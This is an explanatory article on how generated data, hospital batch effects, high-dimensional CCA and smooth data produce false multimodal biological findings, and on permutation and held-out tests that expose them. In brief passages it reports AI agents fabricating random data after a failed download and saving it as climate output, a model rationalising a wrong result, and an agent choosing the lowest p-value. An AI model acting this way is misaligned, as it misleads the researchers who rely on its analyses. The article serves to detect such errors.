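Some values in a dataset may never have been measured. In *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, computational biologist Thomas Burger (2026) is not greatly worried about generative AI output that serves as an idea to test. If a model proposes a protein that cannot work, the laboratory loses time and money, but the experiment will show that the idea was wrong. The danger is greater when generated data replace measurements, because an invented pattern can then become part of the evidence for a discovery.

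Burger suggests judging each use by its worst case, which means asking whether something the model invents could lead to a false biological discovery if nobody notices. In an interview for *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026), he said that an AI step somewhere in a long chain of processing distorts real data more often than AI invents a whole finding.

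Imputation means filling in missing values with estimates. Measurements of RNA in single cells, for example, contain many zeros, some because the gene was inactive and others because the instrument missed the RNA. Imputation software estimates the missing values from similar cells, usually in the same dataset. It adds no new measurements, but a later analysis may treat its estimates as measurements.

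Burger counts imputation among the uses whose risks researchers can control. He argues that exaggerated errors should make unusual samples look ordinary, which hides real effects rather than creating false ones. This does not hold for all methods. In *False signals induced by single-cell imputation*, Andrews and Hemberg (2019) simulated 1,000 cells and 500 genes, with half of the genes varying independently of one another. After imputation with MAGIC or dca, two of the six methods they tested, some of these unrelated genes had correlations above 0.75. A third method, SAVER, created no false correlations in this test.

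Smoothing can produce such correlations because it averages each cell with its neighbours, so the cells are no longer independent. By chance alone, the correlation between two unrelated genes typically varies by about 1/√(n−1), where n is the number of independent cells. For 1,000 cells that is about 0.03. If smoothing leaves the equivalent of only five independent cells, it rises to 0.5, but a standard test will still use n = 1,000, which makes a correlation of that size highly significant.

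Andrews and Hemberg also compared real data from two measurement techniques applied to the same tissues. All six imputation methods reduced the agreement between the techniques on which genes identify each cell type. Most of these methods predate current generative AI, but newer ones are not necessarily reliable. Burger cites the generative model scVI as a valuable addition to imputation, yet *Evaluating imputation methods for single-cell RNA-seq data* found in one comparison that scVI and four other methods added a lot of noise.

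The problem is more direct when a model uses one type of data to fill gaps in another. If it estimates missing RNA levels from the image of a tumour, a later analysis will find a link between image and RNA because the model created it. *From descriptive to generative*, a review of models for RNA measured at known positions in tissue, therefore calls for independent validation before anyone treats generated values as a discovery.

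Agents can also fill gaps in the data without permission. Kuznetsov and colleagues caught agents generating random numbers after a download failed and saving them under names that looked like climate-model output. Their software now stops any analysis whose code does this.

### The AWARE proposal

Many data archives follow the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Kuznetsov and colleagues argue that these principles are not enough for an agent, because a person who reuses the data also brings expert knowledge or can ask whoever produced them. They propose five more requirements, called AWARE.

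| Requirement | What should come with the data |
|---|---|
| Actionable | Access, licence terms and essential information in a form that software can use without a person clicking through a website |
| Well-described | Checked names, units, calendars and grids, together with masks, cell areas and a list of known faults |
| Auditable | A fixed version, a record of where the data came from, and links to the papers that used that version |
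| Recipe-equipped | Tested code that loads the data and handles them correctly |
| Epistemically labelled | The kind of data, such as simulation, reanalysis or direct observation, and the comparisons for which they are suitable |

With such a label, software could have rejected the subtraction of a reanalysis from a future simulation. A recipe could have applied the right cell areas automatically. Kuznetsov and colleagues also want software to check an agent's code before it runs and block operations such as an unweighted average over a grid. This check matters because the agent in the ocean incident had the right file but did not use it.

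People cannot write down everything they know about their data, because some of that knowledge is tacit. A researcher may, for example, recognise a suspicious pattern without being able to give a rule for it. Kuznetsov and colleagues accept this objection and limit their proposal to what people can state. They say the agent should stop and ask the person responsible for the data when the written information is not enough.

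But an agent has to notice that something is wrong before it can ask. In one of their own systems, a query swapped latitude and longitude for more than two years and returned species from the wrong part of the world. When a deep-sea fish appeared in the results for an inland garden, the language model explained that this "signals proximity to marine systems".

Writing down even the knowledge people can state takes a lot of work. To make one archive searchable in ordinary language, researchers had to rewrite 1,768 short descriptions of variables, experiments and models. AWARE is also untested. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest giving the same agent ordinary data and AWARE data and comparing the number of silent errors, but they report no such experiment. Their argument that more capable models will not solve the whole problem is convincing for at least one kind of error, because no model can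 look up a defect that nobody has recorded.

### A checklist for data handling

Most of these checks need only the code, the file lists and a few summary numbers, so a person can do them even when the dataset is far too large to read. The first checks are for errors that affect every later calculation.

1. **Units.** Write down the unit of each main variable before and after every conversion, and compare a typical value with one from an independent source. Rainfall of 0.00002 millimetres per second, for example, is about 1.7 millimetres per day, because a day has 86,400 seconds. Do not rely on the label alone. Kuznetsov and colleagues found precipitation files whose stated unit was wrong.

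2. **Grids and masks.** Find out what kind of grid the data use and which cells the analysis included. Add up the cell areas: for the whole Earth they should come to about 510 million square kilometres. If the agent moved rainfall to another grid, the total amount of water should be the same before and after. Check that longitudes follow one convention, since some datasets run from −180° to 180° and others from 0° to 360°. One climate service confused the two for about fourteen months and gave users in the Western Hemisphere temperatures from near the prime meridian.

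3. **Sample matching across modalities.** Count the samples in each file and again after the agent has combined them. Then pick some at random and follow their identifiers back to the original files. Where possible, use a fact that both files should reflect, such as a patient's recorded sex and the activity of genes on the Y chromosome. In climate data, match places and dates as well. Correct matching still leaves batch effects, which can make two modalities agree for reasons unrelated to the claim.

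4. **Substitutions.** Compare what the plan asked for with what the agent actually used: the models, versions, resolution, region, dates and number of records. A message that a download succeeded is not enough. In one incident, a system stored data for June to August and later supplied them in response to a request for all months. If the agent replaced anything, someone who knows the subject should decide whether the claim still applies.

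5. **Missing and generated values.** Mark every value as measured, imputed or generated, and repeat the main test using only the measured ones. If the effect disappears, it may depend on the estimates, although the smaller sample could also be the reason. Search the code for random-number generators and typed-in results. Look for placeholder values too, since some climate files mark missing data with a number such as 10²⁰, which ruins an average if the code treats it as real.

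6. **Valid comparisons.** For each subtraction, correlation or ranking, state what kind of data is on each side and why the two are comparable. A climate simulation that runs freely does not reproduce the weather of particular dates, so its "1998" need not contain the El Niño of 1998. Monthly averages cannot show how many days exceeded a temperature limit. Someone who knows both kinds of data should do this check, because every file can be correct and the comparison still wrong.

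## How different kinds of data come to agree for the wrong reason

Agreement between two kinds of data is strong evidence only if they mislead for different reasons. Suppose an AI analyst reports that a pattern on tumour slides goes with high activity of a certain gene. A reader may take the agreement between the slides and the RNA profiles as independent confirmation because they come from different instruments, but the same fault can affect both. If each misleads in 10% of studies, independently of the other, both mislead in only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If a shared fault accounts for 8 of those 10 percentage points, both mislead in at least 8%.

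Different kinds of data often share faults. For example, the same hospital may have handled the tissue for both the slide and the RNA. Software then searches a huge number of combinations for the strongest link, and some combinations match by chance. In climate fields and brain maps, neighbouring values resemble each other, so a dataset contains far fewer independent observations than it seems to. Each of these problems can create a convincing association between two kinds of data when the claimed effect does not exist.

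### How software looks for links

*From Classical Machine Learning to Emerging Foundation Models* (Muneer, Waqas and colleagues, 2025) describes canonical correlation analysis (CCA) as a widely adopted method for finding linear relationships between modalities. CCA starts from two tables with the same patients in the rows, such as one of image measurements and one of gene activities. It gives every column a weight and adds up the weighted values in each table, giving each patient one image score and one gene score. It chooses the weights that make the correlation between the two scores as high as possible, and this maximum is the first canonical correlation. It then looks for a second pair of scores that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

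In a similar way, many AI models are trained to pull the image embedding and the molecular embedding of the same sample together, which researchers call alignment. *When to Align, When to Predict?* (Kamai, Van Assel and colleagues, 2026) shows that for linear models, one standard form of alignment gives exactly the same answer as CCA. Both methods look for whatever the two modalities share, with no information about which links are biological.

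### A hospital effect that is stronger than the biology

Kamai and colleagues use a simple model to work out when CCA finds the wrong thing. For example, immune activity in a tumour might affect one measure on the slide and one in the RNA profile, while hospital practice might affect two others: how dark the stain is and how far the RNA has decayed.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
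| k² | Variance that immune activity contributes to each of the two biological measures | 1 |
| gx, gy | Variance of the noise in the biological measure on the slide (gx) and in the RNA (gy) | 1 each |
| nx, ny | Total variance of stain darkness (nx) and of RNA decay (ny) | 1 each |
| h | Covariance of stain darkness and RNA decay, meaning how far they vary together | 0.8 |

A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The biological measures vary together only through immune activity, so their covariance is k², while their variances also include the noise. This gives

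signal correlation = k²/√((k² + gx)(k² + gy)) = 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5

nuisance correlation = h/√(nx × ny) = 0.8/√(1 × 1) = 0.8.

CCA ranks pairs of scores by how strongly they correlate, so the first pair reflects the hospital. An analyst who keeps only that pair loses the biology, and one who also keeps the second has both but can't tell from the output which is which. With several signals and several nuisance factors, CCA is sure to recover all the signals first only if the weakest signal correlation exceeds the strongest nuisance correlation.

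The amount of variation the hospital causes makes no difference here. If stain darkness varied only a tenth as much, nx and h would shrink together and the nuisance correlation would still be 0.8. So a small staining contribution to the differences between slides is not reassuring. Less noise in the biological measures would help, but in this example the noise variance would have to fall from 1 to below 0.25 before the biological correlation exceeded the nuisance correlation.

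Models that predict one modality from the other have a different weakness. They can learn a nuisance before the biology if it causes more variation in the target, because predicting a large swing reduces error more than predicting a small one. In the linear version, such a model compares k²/√(k² + gx) for the biology with h/√nx for the nuisance, where x is the input and y the target. Suppose the nuisance correlation is only 0.4, so that CCA would put the biology first (0.5 against 0.4), but RNA decay, now part of the target, has a variance of 4. Then h is 0.4 × √(1 × 4) = 0.8, which exceeds the biological value of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and the model learns the hospital first. In a simulation with a very noisy target, Kamai and colleagues found that prediction lost the signal at a nuisance correlation of about 0.15, while alignment kept it until about 0.75. The prediction model could even have the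 lower overall error while capturing the nuisance instead of the signal.

Contrastive training, which rewards a model for telling matching pairs from mismatched ones, also failed in the simulation, at a slightly lower nuisance correlation than CCA. A hospital's stain and its RNA decay occur together in every matching pair, so they help the model identify the match just as biology does.

### The same problem in real cells

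Kamai and colleagues also tested real data from 90,243 bone-marrow cells, each measured for both RNA and surface proteins. Using cell types that experts had already labelled, they sorted the correlations between RNA and proteins into signal (those that helped identify the cell type) and nuisance. Full recovery requires the ratio of the weakest signal correlation to the strongest nuisance correlation to be above 1. The average ratio across five runs with different groups of donors was 0.52.

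Biological signal was still present, as about 13 of 20 signal links were stronger than every nuisance link. But combining the modalities helped little. A classifier identified the 44 cell types with an average accuracy of 58.4% from RNA alone and 60.6% from the aligned data, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

In one run, Kamai and colleagues examined what explained the variation in the strongest nuisance link. The processing batch explained 35% of it, the laboratory site 25% and the donor 21%, though these shares overlap and cannot be summed. The phase of the cell's growth cycle and the family of blood cells it belonged to explained almost nothing. The team then removed the average effect of batch and of sequencing depth from both modalities, as many analysts would. The ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.52, because another link that also reflected batch took the first one's place. Batch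 had affected the data in many directions, and the linear correction did not remove all of these effects.

Someone who has only the two modalities may not be able to tell signal from nuisance. The method had relied on known cell types to separate them. When the team replaced such labels with groups that software had found in one of the modalities, the method failed on a dataset pairing the spectra of stars with their brightness over time. It reported recoverable shared signal every time, though it had found none with the real labels.

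### Hospital signatures in tumour slides

Researchers have studied the hospital effect most thoroughly in pathology. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to recognise which hospital a slide came from, using slides from more than 3,000 patients in TCGA, a public tumour collection to which many hospitals contributed. Given one slide from a particular hospital and one from elsewhere, the network ranked them correctly 96.4% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the cancer. After the team standardised the slides' colours, the figure still averaged over 85% for every cancer. A network given only clinical facts about the patients averaged 62%, so differences between the hospitals' patients probably explain little of the result.

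The hospitals also differed in their patients' mutations, cancer stages and survival times. A network can therefore appear to detect a mutation in the tissue when it has only identified where the slide was made. To test for this, Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 characteristics, dividing the slides into training and test data in two ways. In the ordinary test, slides from the same hospital could appear in both sets. In the stricter test, each hospital's slides were all in one set. Of the 56 characteristics the networks could predict in the ordinary test, 20 were no longer detectable in the stricter one.

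| Characteristic | Ranked correctly, ordinary test | Ranked correctly, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 79.8% | 50.7% |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 73.3% | 47.0% |
| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 63.7% | 41.7% |
| Mucus-producing type, colorectal cancer | 78.8% | 71.2% |

Guessing would give 50%. The links between slide and genome in the second and third rows look like hospital effects, although part of the fall may be due to chance because these genetic changes are rare. Associations with characteristics that a pathologist can see, such as tumour grade, mostly held up under the stricter test, as did those with some mutations, including BRAF in colorectal cancer. The stricter test can also discard a real association if it occurs at only one hospital. SAGE also tested its bladder-cancer hypothesis about FABP5 on TCGA patients, so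 hospital effects are worth ruling out there too.

Newer models have the same fault. A pathology foundation model is a large network trained on huge numbers of tissue images, whose embeddings other researchers reuse for their own tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of them and found that their embeddings revealed the hospital more accurately than the type of cancer. When a classifier built on these embeddings made a mistake, it tended to confuse images from the same hospital. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 20 models and 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in every model. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, reports that the hospital could be identified with 88–98% accuracy. Phikon-v2 grouped images mainly by hospital,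 while Virchow2 grouped them mainly by whether the tissue was cancerous, then by hospital. In one case, a classifier confidently called a malignant patch normal because it had learned to associate that hospital with healthy tissue.

A model can contain information about the hospital without using it. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) therefore varied how useful that information was for predicting the diagnosis. They trained classifiers on sets of slides from two hospitals, in which the link between diagnosis and hospital ranged from none to as strong as possible. The test set never contained the link. Across six foundation models and four datasets, accuracy generally fell as the link in the training data grew stronger, so the classifiers were using the hospital as a shortcut. The two models trained on both images and text were the most robust on breast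 cancer slides from TCGA.

Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a common correction that shifts and rescales each hospital's values to make them comparable. It lowered their combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 cases. It often helped on one dataset but almost always hurt on another, perhaps because it also removed some of the biological signal. Processing can even introduce a nuisance factor, as a normalisation step did in a study of microbes in tumours that was later retracted.

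Retraining looks more promising. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that retraining raised every tested model's score on an index that compares the influence of biology with that of the hospital. Gains ranged from 0.05 to 0.37 and brought the scores close to 0.9, where 1 means that biology dominates completely. A checker should still ask which model produced the embeddings and how it scored on such a test.

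### Strong correlations from pure noise

CCA can also report a strong link between two tables of random numbers. Suppose a study has 500 patients and 50 variables in each modality, with no relationship between the modalities. One image variable and one gene variable will typically have a correlation of about 0.04 by chance, and the strongest correlation among all 2,500 pairs will be about 0.16. CCA can find higher correlations because it compares weighted combinations of variables instead of single pairs. Weighting all 50 gene variables to match one image variable gives a correlation of about √(50/500) ≈ 0.32, and weighting the image variables too raises it to 0.6.

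Statisticians have an exact formula for this. Let p be the number of variables in each modality, n the number of samples and c = p/n, where c is at most one half. For pure noise, as p and n grow, the largest canonical correlation in the sample approaches

2√(c(1 − c)).

With p = 50 and n = 500, c is 0.1 and the correlation is 2√(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6. At c = 0.5 it reaches 1, a perfect correlation between unrelated modalities. Each variable is a list of n numbers, which defines a direction in n-dimensional space. The weighted sums of a modality's p variables fill a p-dimensional part of that space. Two such parts must overlap once their dimensions add up to more than n, and any direction in the overlap can be written as a weighted sum of either modality's variables.

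The formula comes from the Wachter distribution, which describes how the squared canonical correlations of unrelated data spread out. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) states the theorem for any independent values without extreme outliers, so the data don't have to follow a bell curve. The review *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) also found, in a simulation, sample correlations far from zero when every true correlation was zero. Correlations among the variables within one modality don't change the result, because CCA can undo them with its weights.

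For 50 variables in each modality, the formula gives these values:

| Samples | Largest correlation expected from pure noise |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 |
| 5,000 | 0.20 |
| 20,000 | 0.10 |

Many multimodal datasets belong in the top rows of the table. *Imaging-anchored multiomics in cardiovascular disease* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies pairing heart images with omics data typically have tens to low hundreds of samples.

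*Mapping brain-behavior space relationships along the psychosis spectrum* used CCA to compare 180 brain measures with 36 symptom measures in 436 patients, and the first canonical correlation was 0.85. When the modalities have different numbers of variables, the correlation expected from pure noise is √(cx(1 − cy)) + √(cy(1 − cx)), where cx and cy are each modality's number of variables divided by the number of samples. Here cx is 180/436 and cy is 36/436, which gives about 0.84. The observed correlation is therefore almost exactly what one would expect if brain and symptoms were unrelated. The researchers reported that the result was not reproducible with their sample size, and only the ninth and twelfth of the 36 pairs of scores passed their significance test.

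Even when a real link exists, CCA may get the details wrong. Helmer and colleagues simulated data with known links in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* and found that the estimated strength of the link and the weights were both unstable at typical sample sizes. They saw the same instability in real brain and behaviour data, where about 1,000 people were too few for stable weights but 20,000 were enough. This matters for AI-generated findings because their explanations usually come from the weights. A report may say that a tissue pattern goes with a particular group of genes, but CCA might have picked out different genes in another sample of patients.

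Recent work suggests at least 50 samples for every variable, according to *Multivariate analytical approaches for investigating brain-behavior relationships*. Two modalities with 50 variables each would then need 5,000 samples. The review *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders* found that most of the studies it covered had fewer than ten participants per variable, and that most had fitted and tested their model on the same people.

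Analysts often reduce each modality to a few variables first. With five variables in each modality and 500 patients, the correlation expected from noise drops from 0.6 to 0.2. But this works only if they choose each modality's variables without using the other modality. If an AI analyst picked the five genes that best matched the images, it has already searched for matches, and the number of variables in the final analysis no longer reflects the size of that search.

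A related method, partial least squares, looks for high covariance instead of high correlation, so it favours whatever varies most within each modality. Its results can therefore look stable across two halves of a dataset even when CCA's do not. If staining varies most, the method may find it in both halves. Stable weights are necessary for a trustworthy finding, but they do not show that the link is biological.

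### Smooth data contain fewer observations than they seem to

Monthly sea temperatures change slowly, so a warm month usually follows a warm month. The lag-one autocorrelation measures this by correlating each value with the next. Two unrelated series that both change slowly will often rise or fall together for long stretches, but an ordinary test treats every month as independent. It makes the same mistake with cells that imputation has smoothed.

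For two unrelated series of n independent values, the squared standard error of their correlation is about 1/n. Now let the series have lag-one autocorrelations a and b, and suppose that the correlation between values fades by the same factor with each further step. The squared standard error becomes

(1/n) × (1 + 2ab + 2(ab)² + 2(ab)³ + …) = (1/n) × (1 + ab)/(1 − ab).

This is the error that one would get from a smaller number of independent values, the effective sample size:

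n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab).

With n = 500 and a = b = 0.9, the result is 500 × 0.19/1.81, or about 52. The 500 months, more than 40 years of data, count as only about 52 independent ones. If the two series have a correlation of 0.2, a test that assumes 500 independent months puts the probability of a correlation at least this strong arising by chance (the p-value) below 0.00001. With 52 months, it is about 0.15. An AI analyst that used the ordinary test with a 5% threshold on many unrelated pairs of such series would declare about half of them significant.

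Both series have to be smooth for this to happen. The effective sample size is the full 500 months if b is zero, because ab is then zero, but only about five months if a and b are both 0.99. Long-term trends have much the same effect, which is why almost any two quantities that have risen since 1950 are strongly correlated.

The same thing happens across space. A climate field with one value per degree of latitude and longitude has 64,800 cells. If temperatures were the same throughout patches of a million square kilometres and independent between patches, the Earth would have about 510 independent patches. Two unrelated fields would typically have a correlation of about 0.04, but with 64,800 cells, any correlation above 0.008 passes an ordinary significance test. Roughly 86% of unrelated pairs would pass. Real temperature fields do not divide into neat patches, and some distant regions vary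 together, so the number of independent observations has to be estimated separately.

### Brain maps and gene expression

Brain researchers compare maps of features such as cortical thickness with atlases that record the activity of thousands of genes across the brain. They calculate how strongly each gene's activity correlates with the map. Then they test whether genes with a common function, such as signalling between neurons, correlate with it more strongly than randomly chosen genes do. An AI analyst can run this procedure in minutes and produce a biological interpretation of the result.

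Fulcher, Arnatkevičiūtė and Fornito (2021), in *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, ran the standard procedure on random maps, which have no biology to explain. On average, a functional group of genes tested as significant over 500 times more often than it should have, in both mouse and human data. Published studies had also reported groups with high false-positive rates more often than other groups. This suggests that the fault has affected the literature, though it does not show which published results are wrong.

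Gene activity often varies gradually across the brain, as do most brain maps, which makes chance matches between them more likely. Genes with a common function also tend to be active in the same places, so if one happens to match a random map, the others probably will too. The standard test compares a group of related genes with random sets of genes, which lack this similarity, so it counts the shared match as many separate pieces of evidence.

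If the activities of 40 genes have an average correlation of 0.2 with one another, the group's average match with a random map varies by chance √(1 + 39 × 0.2) ≈ 3 times as much as that of 40 unrelated genes. At the usual 5% threshold, about 51% of random maps would then give a significant result, ten times the intended rate. Researchers test thousands of groups, so they use much stricter thresholds, but at 0.01%, about 19% of random maps would still pass, 1,900 times the intended rate. A stricter threshold therefore removes far fewer false findings than researchers expect.

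### When more data help and when they make things worse

In the example with the stain and the RNA decay, the biological link had a correlation of 0.5 and the hospital link 0.8. With only 20 patients, CCA would rank the biological link first by chance about one time in twenty. With 200 patients from the same hospitals, it would almost never do so. More data of the same kind therefore make CCA more likely to give the wrong answer. Data from different hospitals can help, but only if the stain and RNA decay are linked differently there. If half the patients came from hospitals where the two were unrelated, and the averages and variances stayed the same, the correlation for the hospital link would fall to 0.4 and CCA would rank the biological link first.

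When data are smooth, a longer record adds far more information than more frequent measurements do. Extending the record from 500 to 1,000 months raises the effective sample size from 52 to about 105. Measuring twice as often over the original 500 months also gives 1,000 values, but neighbouring values are more alike. The autocorrelation rises from 0.9 to about 0.95, and the effective sample size is still only about 53. An ordinary test ignores the autocorrelation, so the share of unrelated pairs that come out as significant rises from about half to 65%. A finer climate grid has the same effect.

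| Cause of the false link | More samples from the same sources | More variables or finer measurement | Does a random held-out part of the data expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared hospital effect | Worse: the link looks more certain | No cure, and new variables may carry the effect too | No: the same hospitals are in both parts |
| Search across many variables | Better: noise gives 0.2 with 5,000 samples instead of 0.6 with 500 | Worse: with 100 variables in each modality and 500 samples, noise gives 0.8 | Yes, if the weights stay fixed |
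| Smoothness in time or space | Better if the record is longer or covers new regions | Worse if the test counts every value as independent | No: neighbouring values are in both parts |

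## Testing an association against chance and shared artefacts

A null model is useful only if it preserves the fault a checker suspects. Suppose tumour slides and RNA profiles are associated because both vary by hospital. Shuffling all the patients together removes this association along with any biological one, so the real data will show a stronger association than the shuffled data whether the cause is the hospital or biology. A checker therefore needs several tests, each suited to a different fault.

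| Test | Fault it can expose | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the outcome labels | A chance result from a wide search | Hospital effects, smooth data |
| Shuffle the pairings between modalities | A chance match between two large sets of variables | Hospital effects, smooth data |
| Shuffle only within each hospital or batch | An effect of that hospital or batch | Any nuisance factor that nobody recorded |
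| Compare with artificial maps or series of equal smoothness | A chance match between two smooth patterns | A processing fault common to both patterns |
| Hold out whole hospitals or regions | A shortcut that works only in familiar places | A fault common to all the places |
| Test an outcome that should show no effect | A nuisance factor that affects both outcomes, even an unrecorded one | A nuisance factor that affects only the claimed outcome |

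### Shuffled labels

To test whether a gene predicts survival, the checker first runs the analysis on the real data. The checker then gives each patient another patient's survival time at random, reruns the analysis, and repeats this many times. If b of m shuffled runs give a result at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(1 + m).

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

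Each shuffled run has to repeat every step that used the survival times. Suppose an AI analyst measures 1,000 genes in 100 patients and picks the one that correlates best with survival. Even if none of the genes matters, the chosen gene will typically have a correlation of about 0.33, and testing that gene alone gives a p-value of about 0.001. If each shuffled run picks its own best gene, those genes also have correlations of about 0.33, and the p-value comes out near 0.5.

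An AI analyst makes many choices that no script fixes in advance, so the best way to include them in a test against chance is to rerun the whole agent on shuffled data. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 real datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). It analysed each dataset 100 times unaltered and 100 times with every column shuffled separately. The team also varied details that should not matter, for example by replacing the column names or telling the agent that the answer was probably yes.

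A "yes" counted as well supported if the average score on the real data was reliably above 50 and the two sets of scores overlapped by less than 20%. Five datasets met both conditions. In a sixth, on schools, the agent leaned towards yes with an average of 55.8, but the overlap was 28%. The other five failed both conditions. Rewolinski and colleagues therefore report that a "yes" was not well supported in six of the 11 datasets, though the agent usually leaned towards no in five of those six. Relying on one run is risky because every dataset produced a "yes" at least once.

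The agent sometimes reported a strong relationship in shuffled data, either because it misunderstood statistical significance or because it ran several tests and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value. To gauge confidence, a second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how often a rerun would give a higher score. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the true frequency, at 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

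This test is expensive because it requires repeated runs, although eight of the 11 classifications settled within five. Shuffling every column separately also removes ordinary relationships, such as the one between height and weight, so an agent might notice that the data are artificial. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest that future tests preserve such relationships.

### Shuffled pairings between modalities

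To test a cross-modal association, the checker can shuffle which RNA profile goes with which slide, leaving the data within each modality unchanged. With 500 patients and 50 variables in each modality, CCA finds a correlation of about 0.6 in pure noise. If the checker reruns CCA after each shuffle, the shuffled correlations will also be around 0.6, which shows that the original result is consistent with chance. If the checker instead keeps the original weights and shuffles only the resulting scores, the shuffled correlations will typically be about 0.04, and the original correlation will wrongly appear highly significant.

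A batch effect, such as a difference between hospitals, can pass a shuffle test. Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, simulated slides and RNA profiles that shared only a batch effect. When that effect was strong, matching pairs agreed significantly more than shuffled pairs.

Le and colleagues recommend shuffled pairings as a negative control and suggest that an association which survives the shuffle probably comes from batch or population structure. This holds if the checker shuffles within batches. A shuffle across the whole dataset also mixes the batches, so an association that survives it needs another explanation, which may be that the measure of success doesn't depend on the pairing. For example, a model that always predicts the average RNA profile can score well on any patient, because most profiles resemble the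 average.

### Shuffling within a hospital or batch

Suppose two hospitals each treat half of the patients. On average, the second hospital stains its slides 2 units darker, and its RNA has decayed 2 units more. Within each hospital, the two measures are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The difference between the hospitals adds 1 to each variance (¼ × 2 × 2) and creates a covariance of 1, so the correlation across all patients is 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5.

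If the checker shuffles all the RNA profiles together, the correlation drops to about zero, which makes the observed 0.5 look highly significant. But when the profiles are shuffled only within each hospital, so that each slide is still paired with a profile from its own hospital, the correlation stays at about 0.5. Differences between hospitals are therefore enough to explain the apparent link between slide and RNA.

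Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, proved that this kind of shuffle also measures what remains after accounting for the hospital:

remaining covariance = observed covariance − average covariance after shuffling within hospitals.

In the example, that is 1 − 1 = 0. The same method works for a model that predicts a disease. In one of Chaibub Neto's simulations, the disease had no effect on the measurements, but a nuisance factor affected them and was more common among the sick. The model still ranked a sick person above a healthy one about 75% of the time. Shuffling the disease labels within levels of the nuisance factor gave a p-value of 0.59. In another simulation, where the disease did affect the measurements, the model ranked such pairs correctly about 98% of the time with the real labels and close to 90% with the shuffled ones,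 and the p-value was below 0.0001.

Chaibub Neto uses the accuracy that remains after shuffling to measure how much a model relies on the nuisance factor. *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) objects that this accuracy can be high even when the factor is harmless. If 90% of one hospital's patients are sick, most of them will still be labelled "sick" after the labels are shuffled within that hospital. A model that detects the disease itself will therefore remain fairly accurate, even if the hospital has no effect on the measurements. This objection weakens the p-value less than the measure, because the model should still be more accurate with the real labels than with labels shuffled within each hospital.

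The test cannot work if one hospital supplied all the sick patients and another all the healthy ones, since shuffling within each hospital would change nothing. It also requires a record of the right factor. In TCGA, different hospitals contributed different types of cancer, so a checker may have to shuffle within both hospital and cancer type, which leaves small groups. Steiner and colleagues examined five models that estimate from a slide whether a tumour has many mutations. When they compared only patients from the same hospital, the share of correctly ranked pairs was 19 to 24 percentage points lower.

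### Artificial maps and series of equal smoothness

Shuffling the values of a climate field or a brain map destroys its smoothness, so a chance association can too easily look significant when compared with the shuffled versions. The checker instead needs surrogates, which are artificial maps or series with the same smoothness as the original but no connection to the other dataset.

*STcompare* (Clifton, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes surrogates for maps of gene activity in tissue by shuffling a map's values and then smoothing them. It sets the amount of smoothing by comparing variograms, curves that show how much values differ at each distance. In a test on 100 unrelated but smooth maps, an ordinary significance test produced 4,928 false positives in 9,900 comparisons (50%). Using surrogates reduced this to 400 (4%), close to the intended 5%.

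Brain researchers often use a spin test, which projects the surface of the brain onto a sphere and rotates one map by a random angle. The rotation preserves the map's pattern exactly, but *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation* points out that the test works only for the cortical surface. Maps that include deeper regions need another method, such as shuffling and smoothing.

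For a time series, analysts can make surrogate data by splitting the measurements into waves of different frequencies, shifting each wave by a random amount and adding the waves back together. *EEG-to-fMRI synthesis of task-evoked and spontaneous brain activity* (2025) warns that these surrogates can give false positives if the values do not follow a bell curve or if the behaviour of the series changes over time. A refined version of the method corrects the distribution of values. Climate records with a warming trend have the second problem, so the checker should remove the trend from both series before testing them.

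Which side of the comparison the checker randomises also matters. When brain researchers compare a group of genes with randomly chosen ones, they can get false positives. Fulcher and colleagues avoid these by leaving the genes alone and randomising the brain map, so genes that rise and fall together in the real data also do so in the null model.

### Held-out hospitals and outcomes that should show no effect

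Howard and colleagues showed that models were relying on hospital-specific features by keeping all of a hospital's slides in either the training data or the test data. Le and colleagues recommend the same precaution for studies that pair heart images with molecular data, since a hospital with its own scanner may also be the only source of tissue. They also suggest leaving out one hospital at a time. The number of hospitals then matters more than the number of patients. If an association had no general basis, its direction in each new hospital would be equally likely to match or contradict the original finding, and all five of five new hospitals would match it one time in 32.

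For climate data, the checker should hold out a whole region or a continuous period and leave a gap around it. If the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.9 and falls by the same factor with each further month, it takes about 22 months to reach 0.1 (0.9²² ≈ 0.098). A test period that starts one month after the training period is therefore far from independent of it.

Testing an association on a held-out hospital's data will not reveal a fault that all the hospitals' data share, such as an error a processing program introduced into the whole dataset. A real association may also fail this test because the hospitals differ in ways that hide it, so a failure needs investigation too.

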